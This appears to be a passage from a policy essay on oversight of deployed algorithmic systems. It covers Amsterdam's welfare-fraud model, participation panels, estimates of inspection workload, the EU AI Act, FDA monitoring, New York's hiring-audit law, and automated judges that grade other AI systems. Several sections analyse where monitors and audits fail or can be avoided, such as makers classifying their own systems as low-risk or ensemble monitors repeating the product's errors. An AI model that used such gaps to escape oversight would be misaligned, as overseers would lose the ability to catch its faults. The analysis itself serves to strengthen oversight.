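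The city's first bias test, in May 2022, gave the council's fears some support. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones. The caseworkers were also biased, but toward wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

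The model looked less fair to non-Dutch applicants by one measure and less fair to Dutch applicants by another. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch did not warrant investigation. Both results are possible because the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and only 35% of Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is reasonable, but it rests on values, and the people who would bear the burden have a strong claim to take part in it.

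Engineers largely closed the nationality gap by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases, but this widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the revised model. The model was biased again, mostly in the opposite direction from the first test. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

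Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model performed better than the old process and raised fewer false alarms, although the bias results were inconclusive. The comparison is difficult because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

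The Participation Council clearly changed the model's variables. It is less clear that the council helped end the project, since the city continued for 20 months after the council's advice and stopped only when it had the pilot's results. Ending the project didn't end the discrimination, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on the rising cost of living and the burden of paperwork, which no change to the software could fix.

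### Consultation without influence

Tokenism means consulting people with no intention of acting on what they say. It is hard to prove, because an organisation can also have good reasons to reject advice. A subtler problem is that objections to the basic idea of a system can be filtered out before participation begins. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that this happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county's four-year process included an external ethical review and two evaluations, but its 2024 evaluation covered only accuracy and racial disparities, not whether the software should treat poverty as a sign of risk at all.

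Child-welfare workers changed the system's results while working on individual cases, not as a panel. According to research cited in the study, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and White children in the rate at which reports led to further action. The workers reduced it to 9% by considering each family's wider circumstances and allowing for the algorithm's limits. This was a much better result than in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, where doctors' choices barely changed the share of Black patients. But the workers' discretion gave families no say in whether the county should use the software.

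To avoid tokenism, an agency can consult a panel before it buys a system and let the panel recommend against having one. It should also answer each objection in writing. The running log that Barker and colleagues propose would make those answers easier to check and reveal leading questions, though an agency could still ignore the panel.

Consultation is not rare. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects that involved people in the design, use or oversight of AI. This count doesn't show how often participants changed anything, so a written record of objections and responses would be more informative.

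### Pay and capture

Unpaid panels favour people with spare time and money. A claimant may need to arrange transport or care, and a fee could reduce their benefits unless the agency exempts it. Paying members costs little compared with reviewing files. If 12 members each worked six hours a month at $30 an hour, the bill would be $2,160 a month, about what SSA spends on 13 of its reviews. A more serious concern is that members may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them. This would be less likely if an outside body paid them a fixed fee regardless of their verdict.

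Members who rely on the agency's staff for information can also come to share its outlook, which is a form of capture. Choosing new members by lottery every year or two limits this, but inexperienced members depend more on staff briefings. Van der Vliet, by contrast, had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. A panel could combine members chosen by lottery with nominees from claimants' organisations, and have its own budget to hire a technical adviser.

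The agency should not be able to abolish a panel that criticises it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) repealed the Participation Council's founding ordinance. The city's executive had proposed the repeal in December 2023, weeks after the pilot ended. The timing doesn't show that the two events were connected, but the city could abolish the body that advised it. A panel established under national law would be better protected.

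A national programme could also recruit and train members for many agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes representatives for people subject to AI decisions, drawing on how drug development involves the public.

### When experts and claimants disagree

Experts as well as claimants may object to software that could refuse a claim. Officials may worry that claimants will reject all such software. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported it and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. Among the experts, Deloitte approved Smart Check, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, called for it to end. He warned that equalising errors by nationality could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, for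 example.

People without specialist training can also raise issues that a small team of experts might miss. Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, analysed online workers' comments on the possible harms of more than 700 algorithms used by US governments. On average, each additional reviewer, up to the maximum of five, raised new topics, but fewer than the one before. These reviewers were not necessarily affected by the algorithms, and a concern they raised might prove unfounded. Their comments are therefore more useful for deciding what experts should investigate than for estimating how often a harm occurs.

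Many disagreements are easier to handle if the agency separates the questions involved. Suppose examiners find that 20 refusals were correct on the evidence in the files, because each applicant had reported working 20 hours a week. Claimants on the panel object that the form asks about "work" without saying "paid," so people list the hours they spend caring for a relative. Both groups are right, because the software handled the form correctly but the form is misleading. A vote on whether the refusals were right would discard one of these findings. If the agency records both, engineers can leave the software alone while officials correct the form and reopen the 20 claims.

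## Can human inspection keep pace with the number of deployed systems?

Amsterdam's Participation Council had one welfare system to consider, but a national government may have to oversee thousands. The time an expert spends inspecting one system is not available for the others.

### How many systems are in use?

The best count comes from American medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 of these devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

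If the 9% figure mentioned earlier held for the current list, about 145 devices would have a monitoring plan and nearly 1,470 would not. This is a rough estimate because the 9% comes from a review of an earlier list. Some hospitals may also monitor a tool even if its maker has no plan.

The FDA's list of AI devices is an imperfect guide to how much inspection is needed. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA calls it "not a comprehensive resource", because it relies on AI-related terms appearing in devices' public summaries. Some AI devices only speed up imaging and make no decisions about the patient. An entry also doesn't show how many hospitals use the device, and the number can be large. The second version of Epic's sepsis model was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025.

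Counts for public agencies are less reliable. New York City publishes a yearly report on its agencies' algorithmic tools, and a city spokesperson said the March 2026 edition documented a record number. But a state audit noted that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026)), so the record could reflect more tools or more honest reporting. Hiring software is even harder to count, because employers in the city post audit summaries on their own websites.

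### What drives the workload

Suppose a government wants to detect serious errors that occur once in 1,000 decisions. Each inspection then needs about 3,000 random decisions, however many the system makes. If a review takes ten minutes, one inspection takes 500 hours. For 1,000 systems inspected every quarter, the total is:

3,000 reviews × 10 minutes × 4 quarters × 1,000 systems = 2,000,000 hours a year

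If each reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year reading files, the government would need about 1,330 reviewers to read 12 million decisions a year. The Social Security Administration reviewed about one thirty-fourth as many approvals of new claims in fiscal year 2024.

The total would stay the same if every system made twice as many decisions, but other changes affect it a great deal. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

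| Change | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 1,330 |
| Look for error rates of 1 in 100 (300 reviews) | 0.2 million | 130 |
| Inspect once a year | 0.5 million | 330 |
| Use two readers, and a third when they split | 4.1 million | 2,750 |
| Spend 30 minutes on each review | 6 million | 4,000 |
| Inspect after every monthly update | 6 million | 4,000 |
| Apply the same standard to each of five groups of people | 10 million | 6,670 |
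| Inspect separately at each of 20 sites | 40 million | 26,670 |

Because these changes multiply, separate inspections for five groups at each of 20 sites would take about 133,000 reviewers, more than any government is likely to hire. But about 670 reviewers could inspect all 20,000 installations once a year if they looked only for error rates of 1 in 100. Human inspection can therefore keep pace with a large number of systems when errors are fairly common or a system behaves the same way everywhere, but not when reviewers have to find rare errors separately at every site and in every group.

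Some sites are also too small for the standard inspection of 3,000 decisions. If a clinic's software makes 600 decisions a quarter, the staff could read them all in 100 hours and find most of that quarter's errors. But even if they found none, the software's underlying error rate could be as high as 0.5%.

Inspection also has to continue for as long as a device is in use. The FDA reviews a device before it goes on sale, but a panel has to return every quarter. Inspecting the devices authorised in 2025 at one site each would take about 440 full-time reviewers, and the devices authorised in 2026 would require more.

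Reviewers also need expertise in the field where a system is used. By the end of 2025, 76% of the devices on the FDA's list were for radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found few devices in many of the specialties that provide much of American care. On the assumptions above, reviewing each of the 1,614 listed devices at just one site would require about 2,150 reviewers, and roughly 1,640 of them would be radiologists. Hospitals would have to take those radiologists away from reading patients' scans.

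### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected practitioners' views on these problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with more than 250 participants from government, industry and universities.

Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of expanding human monitoring during a rapid rollout as a separate barrier. As a system gains users or locations, reviewers have more outputs to check. Participants asked how human reviewers should work alongside AI models that grade outputs, and Rao and colleagues leave the right balance as an open question. Participants also said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that qualified staff are hard to hire. An organisation without qualified staff may monitor the wrong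 things and become overconfident.

These are the opinions of people who were already interested in monitoring, and NIST did not measure how many reviewers organisations have or how far behind they are. Its findings do point to work that the table leaves out. Monitoring depends heavily on what a system is for, so somebody has to decide what counts as an error before reviewers can check any files. If writing that standard and preparing the files took 200 hours a year for each system, this would add only 10% to the 2,000 hours of quarterly inspections. For a yearly inspection of 300 files, though, the preparation would take four times as long as the reading.

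### The EU's AI Act

The law determines who must do this work. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules, covering "high-risk" systems such as hiring and public benefits software and many medical devices. Makers must train these systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and design them so that people can oversee and override them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to trained staff with the authority to carry it out. After launch, makers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents. The Act sets no minimum number of benefits or hiring decisions that a person must read.

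Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the data and oversight rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and benefits software. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

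If a system is on the market before its start date, the Act applies only once the maker significantly changes its design. Until then, the maker can keep selling identical copies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a benefits agency that launched its software in 2027 would have about three years. A private employer's hiring software could stay exempt indefinitely. The exemption gives makers a reason to put off improvements, and a system can drift even if its design doesn't change.

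The timetable for monitoring is more confusing, because the EU postponed the article of the Act that defines a high-risk system but not the duties to monitor these systems and report incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists those duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But a maker could argue that none of its products legally counts as high-risk until 2028, so it has nothing to monitor.

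National authorities will be responsible for most enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office can demand information, carry out on-site inspections and impose fines. The Office's exclusive powers mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, so national authorities would usually remain responsible for a small firm's hiring tool based on another company's model.

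### The FDA's powers and plans

American law gives the FDA more control over medical devices before they go on sale than afterwards. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, explains that the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already in use. The FDA has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has said that the agency alone can't oversee AI after launch.

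In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" for medical devices that use generative AI in return for closer monitoring once they are on the market. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), this monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests, checks for drift and independent clinicians' reviews of real cases. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring, although clinicians, hospitals and insurers might have a role.

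Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software on one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The point about versions is a good one, because no test before launch could have revealed the breast-screening failure described by the Royal College of Radiologists, which began after an upgrade to the mammography system. But patients would benefit from the trade only if somebody did the monitoring, and the 9% figure is a reason to doubt that. The FDA would also create more work for clinicians who are already hard to find.

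The FDA may not make this trade. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers. The FDA took comments until 19 October, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could be months or years away. Because the FDA's discussion paper covers only generative AI, a policy based on it might not change how older kinds of medical AI are monitored.

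### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026). State auditors have checked how well the city enforces the law.

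In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach of the law, while the state's auditors found at least 17. If the auditors were right, the city noticed no more than about 6% of the possible breaches. A possible breach does not prove that a tool discriminated against anyone.

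The city had also received only two complaints in two years. This is very weak evidence that employers were complying, because an applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software scored them. Complaining was also difficult. When the auditors made 12 test calls, the city routed only three correctly. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

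Better enforcement would still miss employers that the law does not cover. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the law applies only when a tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer can avoid the audit by giving that role to managers. This would be reasonable if the managers really examined the candidates, but if they only glance at some of the scores, as in the case the UK's data protection regulator described, an employer could avoid the audit with almost no human review. State lawmakers have proposed bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers and software vendors.

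### Inspection by risk

A regulator can avoid most of the inspection work by concentrating on the systems that could do the most harm. The FDA's discussion paper sorts generative AI functions by how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be. In one example, software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is rated less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, although both act on their own. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much monitoring each level of risk would need. The American Hospital Association also wants monitoring to depend on risk, 24x7 Magazine reports.

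Suppose a regulator puts 100 of its 1,000 systems in the highest risk group and inspects them fully every quarter. Once a year, it inspects 300 files from each of another 300 systems, and it does not inspect the other 600. The total inspection time falls from 2,000,000 hours a year to 215,000, which is the work of about 143 reviewers.

Nobody would then look at the 600 systems in the lowest group, and some of them would probably be there by mistake. Makers have an incentive to understate the risk, and the law often lets them classify their own systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a maker can conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it is used in a high-risk field. The maker must document this assessment and register the system, and authorities can request the assessment.

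The regulator could check the sorting by inspecting 30 of the 600 systems, chosen at random, each year. Reviewing 300 files per system would take 1,500 hours a year, the work of one reviewer. If 30 of the 600 had a serious fault that an inspection would reveal, a year's sample would have about a 79% chance of including at least one.

Coleman and Pencina propose concentrating instead on medical devices that could do real harm and whose answers to identical inputs can vary. Devices that adapt to new data would undergo the manufacturer's original tests again at longer and longer intervals. For example, if the intervals were 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, a device that kept passing would need three tests in its first three years, compared with 12 quarterly ones. But a fault that began just after the third test, in month 21, could last two years.

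Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. The benefits agency's software might always take the stricter of two defensible readings, and a surveillance scheme that looked for varying answers would miss this. The original test data also can't include kinds of patients who appeared later. Coleman and Pencina would allow hospitals to add their own data, which would help if the hospitals had staff to label it.

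### Shared inspection

When many sites use the same model, they can share much of the work of reviewing it. If each of the 731 hospitals with Epic's second sepsis model reviewed 3,000 cases a quarter, they would need about 975 full-time reviewers for that model alone. A shared panel that reviewed 3,000 cases a quarter drawn from all the hospitals would need little more than one full-time reviewer.

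However, the shared panel would see only about four cases from each hospital. Suppose a faulty data connection makes the software wrong in 20% of cases at one hospital. There is a 41% chance that the software would get all four of that hospital's cases right. Even if the panel caught an error, a single error among 3,000 cases would not stand out. Local differences matter for this model, since each hospital needs its own alert threshold.

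The hospitals could combine the two approaches. If a shared panel reviewed 3,000 cases a quarter and each hospital reviewed another 100 of its own, they would need about 34 full-time reviewers in total. If the AI system had a 20% error rate at one hospital, that hospital would almost certainly notice the problem in its 100 cases. If it found no errors, it could rule out an error rate above about 3%, but rarer local faults could still be missed.

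Coleman and Pencina suggest another form of sharing, in which hospitals that use the same device send summary figures to a common registry. The registry would look for outliers and alert the hospitals, the manufacturer and, where appropriate, the FDA. This needs very little expert time, and it could reveal both faults in a device and problems with how a hospital uses it.

A comparison between hospitals can't reveal a fault that they all share. If a model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases everywhere, no hospital would look unusual. The hospitals would also have to define sepsis the same way, and Epic and its critics could not agree on a definition. Because the registry would be voluntary, hospitals with the fewest staff might never join, though they may be the least able to find faults on their own.

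### Incident reports

Incident reporting takes almost none of reviewers' time until someone reports a problem, and it can reveal errors too rare to find in a sample of practical size. Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions a year and ten of them are disastrously wrong. Reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million randomly chosen decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing one of the ten. If each victim had a 30% chance of reporting the error, there would be a 97% chance of at least one report.

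Reports are much less useful for finding errors that people don't notice. Patients in Bern could not have reported that BEACON's estimate of their risk fell when their laboratory tests were out of date. A refused claimant may assume that the refusal was correct. A city can receive very few reports, as the two complaints in New York show. The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of errors. Two reports a month could come from 100 wrongful refusals if 2% were reported, or from four if half were.

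Participants in the NIST workshops also said that companies have little incentive to report their own incidents, and that which incidents become known depends heavily on news coverage. Papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed add that each incident database uses its own criteria, and that some harms are spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any individual case. If hiring software lowered every older applicant's score by a few points, no single rejection would look like an incident.

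Reports of faults are most useful for deciding what reviewers should check. If three claimants report that the software ignored a scanned letter, the panel can review 100 claims with scanned letters to estimate how common the fault is.

### Auditors paid by vendors

Vendors could pay for inspection, since they profit from the systems. At the roughly $170 that SSA spends on a review, quarterly inspections of 3,000 decisions each would cost about $2 million a year per system. A ten-minute review should cost much less. Divided among 731 hospitals, $2 million is about $2,800 a year for each. A startup with three customers would have to charge each of them about $680,000 a year, so full inspection could keep small companies out of the market.

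Whoever pays for an audit often chooses the auditor. Under New York's law, the employer commissions its own audit, and an auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every vendor and assign the auditors itself, so that an auditor's income wouldn't depend on pleasing the company. A fee would also be a steadier arrangement than Utah's volunteer reviewers, who could hardly cover hundreds of systems.

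An independent auditor also needs access to the records. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point to financial auditing, where outside auditors see a company's internal records but keep them confidential. If a vendor supplied only the cases it selected, even a well-paid auditor could learn very little from reading all 3,000.

Funding inspection through vendor fees would leave some systems uninspected, because hospitals and agencies also build their own. The fees also would not quickly increase the number of radiologists. If every vendor tried to hire from the same small group of specialists, the main result might be higher pay for reviewers.

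### Audit standards boards

Manheim and colleagues argue that audits also need a permanent body to set and update the rules for auditors. In their view, companies' internal audits can easily become a way to look safe without being safe, and outside audits are better but need credible standards. They do not trust industry to write these standards. They compare their proposed board with the independent bodies that oversee aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines.

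The main reason for a permanent board is that AI changes quickly. Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to new underlying models and gained the ability to work with images. They conclude that a standard written today is unlikely to be good enough a year from now. Their argument is mostly about general-purpose models. The benefits agency's software may change less, but it would have the same problem if a supplier rebuilt it on a general-purpose model.

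A board could set the minimum sample for expert panels, require blind review and specify how to measure reviewers' detection rates. Hospitals could then compare their results, and an auditor could not make a system look better by reading fewer files. In New York, a common standard might also have reduced the gap between the one problem the city found and the 17 the state found, if the city's reviewers had followed it.

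However, a board does not add reviewers, and its standards could be too weak. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies can gain influence over the bodies that regulate them, as drug companies have. A standard can also omit a harm, as New York's hiring law omits disability bias.

Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product. A regulator could apply this idea by checking the panels that review the software. Suppose each of the 1,000 systems has its own panel, which judges 3,000 files a quarter, and the regulator rereads 100 of those files without seeing the panel's verdicts. This would take the regulator about 67,000 hours a year, or 44 reviewers, and the panels would still need 1,330 reviewers of their own. The regulator could identify panels that were careless or had never opened the files, but it would miss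 any mistake that its own reviewers shared with the panel.

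## Can automated judges extend expert review?

Most of the panels' 1,330 reviewers would spend their days reading decisions that turn out to be correct. An automated judge, an AI model that grades another system's decisions against experts' standards, could do much of that reading. At the benefits agency, it could grade all 100,000 decisions a month while examiners wrote the standards and checked a sample of the grades. But the judge could make its own mistakes and repeat them across thousands of files.

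### Building a judge from expert standards

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, by Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), describes how to build such a judge. All of them are affiliated with Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems and so has a stake in the method.

The researchers begin by interviewing senior experts, who examine the same AI outputs and explain how they would judge them. The researchers then look for steps that recur across experts and turn them into written standards. At the benefits agency, examiners might all check whether the software used the claimant's latest medical report, and that check would become a criterion.

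Other experts then apply the standards to a sample of outputs without seeing one another's answers, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If the experts often disagree, the standards are probably ambiguous, so the researchers revise them. The researchers aim for at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa.

Next, engineers adjust the judge until its grades match the experts'. The standards stay fixed at this stage, because otherwise the engineers could improve the match by redefining an error to suit the judge. They then test the judge on cases they have held back, with a target F1 score above 0.70. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. If a judge detects 80% of errors and 60% of its flags are right:

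F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.69

That judge would narrowly fail. A judge that passes can grade every decision, but experts should keep grading new random samples without seeing its grades, because the test covered only old cases.

Goldfarb and colleagues tried the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts sorted the cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and marked whether a state controlled the outlet. On about 150 test items, the experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.83 for type and 0.69 for state control. The judge's F1 against the settled labels was 0.81 for type and 0.97 for state control. The judge did worse on the rarer types, since the 0.81 gives common types more weight and falls to 0.75 when every type counts equally. For political neutrality, the experts' alpha was 0.72 and the judge's F1 was 0.86.

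Two AI coding agents did much worse. They wrote their own standards from a short task description and example prompts, answers and citations, without seeing any expert labels. When identifying bad sources, the expert-based judge agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of the experts' reasoning, because nobody told the agents which kinds of source counted as bad. A short definition might have closed some of the gap. The expert-based judge was much weaker at scoring whole answers, where its correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.37. These results come from news reporting, which differs from making decisions about people, and Goldfarb and colleagues accept that each new field needs its own experts and standards.

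### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses an automated judge to grade chatbots' answers to health questions against physicians' criteria, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care. To test the judge, 186 of the project's 262 physicians marked whether answers met 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians split on 22.5% of them. The automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 on the average of its F1 scores for criteria met and criteria not met. A judge that marked every criterion as met would have scored about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another.

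Newer models have not clearly exceeded that level. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a freely available model, on the same cases, and it scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians graded against their colleagues. But in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 English cases where the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728. Together, the results suggest that whether judges or physicians score higher depends on the cases, though the second sample is small.

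Matching physicians is a modest achievement for an automated judge when physicians disagree this often. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 82% was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Better case files might therefore reduce disagreement more than different physicians would, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

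Automated judges can grade far more material than experts can. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, against 41,180 criteria. A physician spending one minute per criterion would have needed about 690 hours. However, the study checked the judge on chatbot answers from HealthBench, and the judge's accuracy may differ on search summaries.

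### Five models as a second opinion

Another approach, which needs no written standards, is to run several models on the same cases as the system and have experts review the cases where the answers differ. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ensembled Monitoring Model built at Stanford for software that looks for bleeding in the skull on CT scans. A hospital can use it with a commercial product whose inner workings are secret, because it needs only the product's answers.

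The monitor consists of five neural networks with different designs, which the researchers trained on 18,370 scans from a public collection. Each network classifies a scan as showing a bleed or not, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial product. If the product reports a bleed and at most two networks agree, the monitor warns the radiologist to look more closely. If the product reports no bleed, the monitor issues the warning only when all five networks disagree.

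Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans. The table shows how often all five networks agreed with an FDA-cleared commercial product.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If radiologists reread every scan on which at least one network disagreed with the product, they would read 45% of the scans and see 77% of the product's errors. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* emphasises that the monitor missed the product's mistake in only 4% of cases, but that is a share of all scans, including those the product got right. Of the 592 scans the product got wrong, all five networks repeated the mistake on 138, or 23%. Most of these involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like blood. A radiologist who sees unanimous agreement on such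 a scan may check it less carefully than they would without the monitor.

The warnings are also less useful where bleeding is rare. When 5% of patients had a bleed, correcting the doubtful reports of bleeding raised their accuracy by 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. For reports of no bleeding, accuracy rose by 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%, because nearly all those reports were already right. These gains depend on radiologists correcting every error they are warned about. According to Stanford HAI, the monitor also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, and each new task needs its own labeled data.

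If the benefits agency trained five networks on the same old decisions as its software, all five might learn that claims with thin medical files are usually denied, and their outputs would match the software's worst refusals.

### Correcting the judge's count

A judge can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, provided that experts measure them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general way to combine a few expert labels with many machine predictions. The experts grade a random sample that the judge has also graded, and the difference between their counts corrects the judge's overall figure:

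estimated error rate = share of all decisions the judge flags + (errors the experts find − decisions the judge flags in the same sample) / sample size

Suppose the judge flags 7,000 of the month's 100,000 decisions, or 7%. Examiners read 500 random decisions and find 25 errors, but the judge flagged 35 of the same 500. The judge overcounted by 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected error rate is an estimated 5%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction for reviewers' mistakes, this correction doesn't require the agency to know the judge's detection rate or false-flag rate in advance.

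The estimate can also be more precise than the experts' count alone. If 5% of decisions are wrong, the count from 500 expert reviews has a variance (a measure of how much it would vary from one random sample to another) of 0.05 × 0.95 / 500. With the judge, experts have to estimate only the difference between its verdicts and theirs. Suppose the two differ on 2% of decisions, half of them errors the judge misses and half of them false flags. The variance is then about 0.02 / 500, as long as the judge grades so many decisions that chance hardly affects its own count. To get the same precision without the judge, the agency would need:

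500 × (0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02 ≈ 1,190 expert reviews

The margin of error shrinks from about 1.9 to 1.2 percentage points. To get the smaller margin for 1,000 systems every quarter, at ten minutes a review, a government would need about 220 full-time reviewers with such judges and about 530 without them.

The gain disappears if the judge differs from the experts on 5% of decisions. By the same calculation, the 500 reviews would then be worth only 475, so the agency would do slightly better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's figures less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, the 500 reviews would be worth about 645 at 5% disagreement and about 1,330 at 2%.

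If experts find 5% of decisions wrong, a judge that never flags anything still agrees with them on 95%. An agency that buys a judge should therefore ask for its detection and false-flag rates as well as its agreement rate.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The judge that differs on 2% of decisions saves more than half only because its verdicts are right 98% of the time, while the software is right 95%. In the paper's experiments, savings of more than half appeared only when leading models graded much weaker ones. The newest systems, which most need inspection, will often have no judge that is clearly better than they are.

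### Rare errors

The calculation is much less favourable for the serious errors that occur once in 1,000 decisions. Suppose a judge detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other decisions. Among 100,000 decisions, it would flag 80 of the 100 serious errors and 999 decisions without one. With the simple correction, the number of false flags would vary so much between samples that 500 expert reviews would be only as informative as about 50 without the judge. With the best weight, they would be as informative as about 530, a gain of 6%. A judge helps much in measuring a rare error only if it disagrees with experts less often than the error occurs.

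The same judge would be excellent at finding errors. If examiners spent about 180 hours reading all 1,079 flagged files, they would see 80 of the 100 serious errors, compared with an expected one in a random sample of the same size. The agency could reopen those 80 claims and look for a common cause. It would still know little about the files the judge passed, because even if examiners found no serious errors in a random sample of 500 of them, the passed files could still contain about 590. Examiners should also read the flagged files mixed with others, without knowing which were flagged, or they may find fault with files simply because the judge flagged them.

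Developers who control a system can sometimes make its rare failures more common in order to measure them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used this idea to estimate failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from 1,024 labeled outputs. Most ordinary samples with the same number of labels contained no failures. The estimates could be far too low or too high when the sample covered a type of failure poorly. An agency that buys its software would probably need the supplier's help to use this method.

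### Shared blind spots

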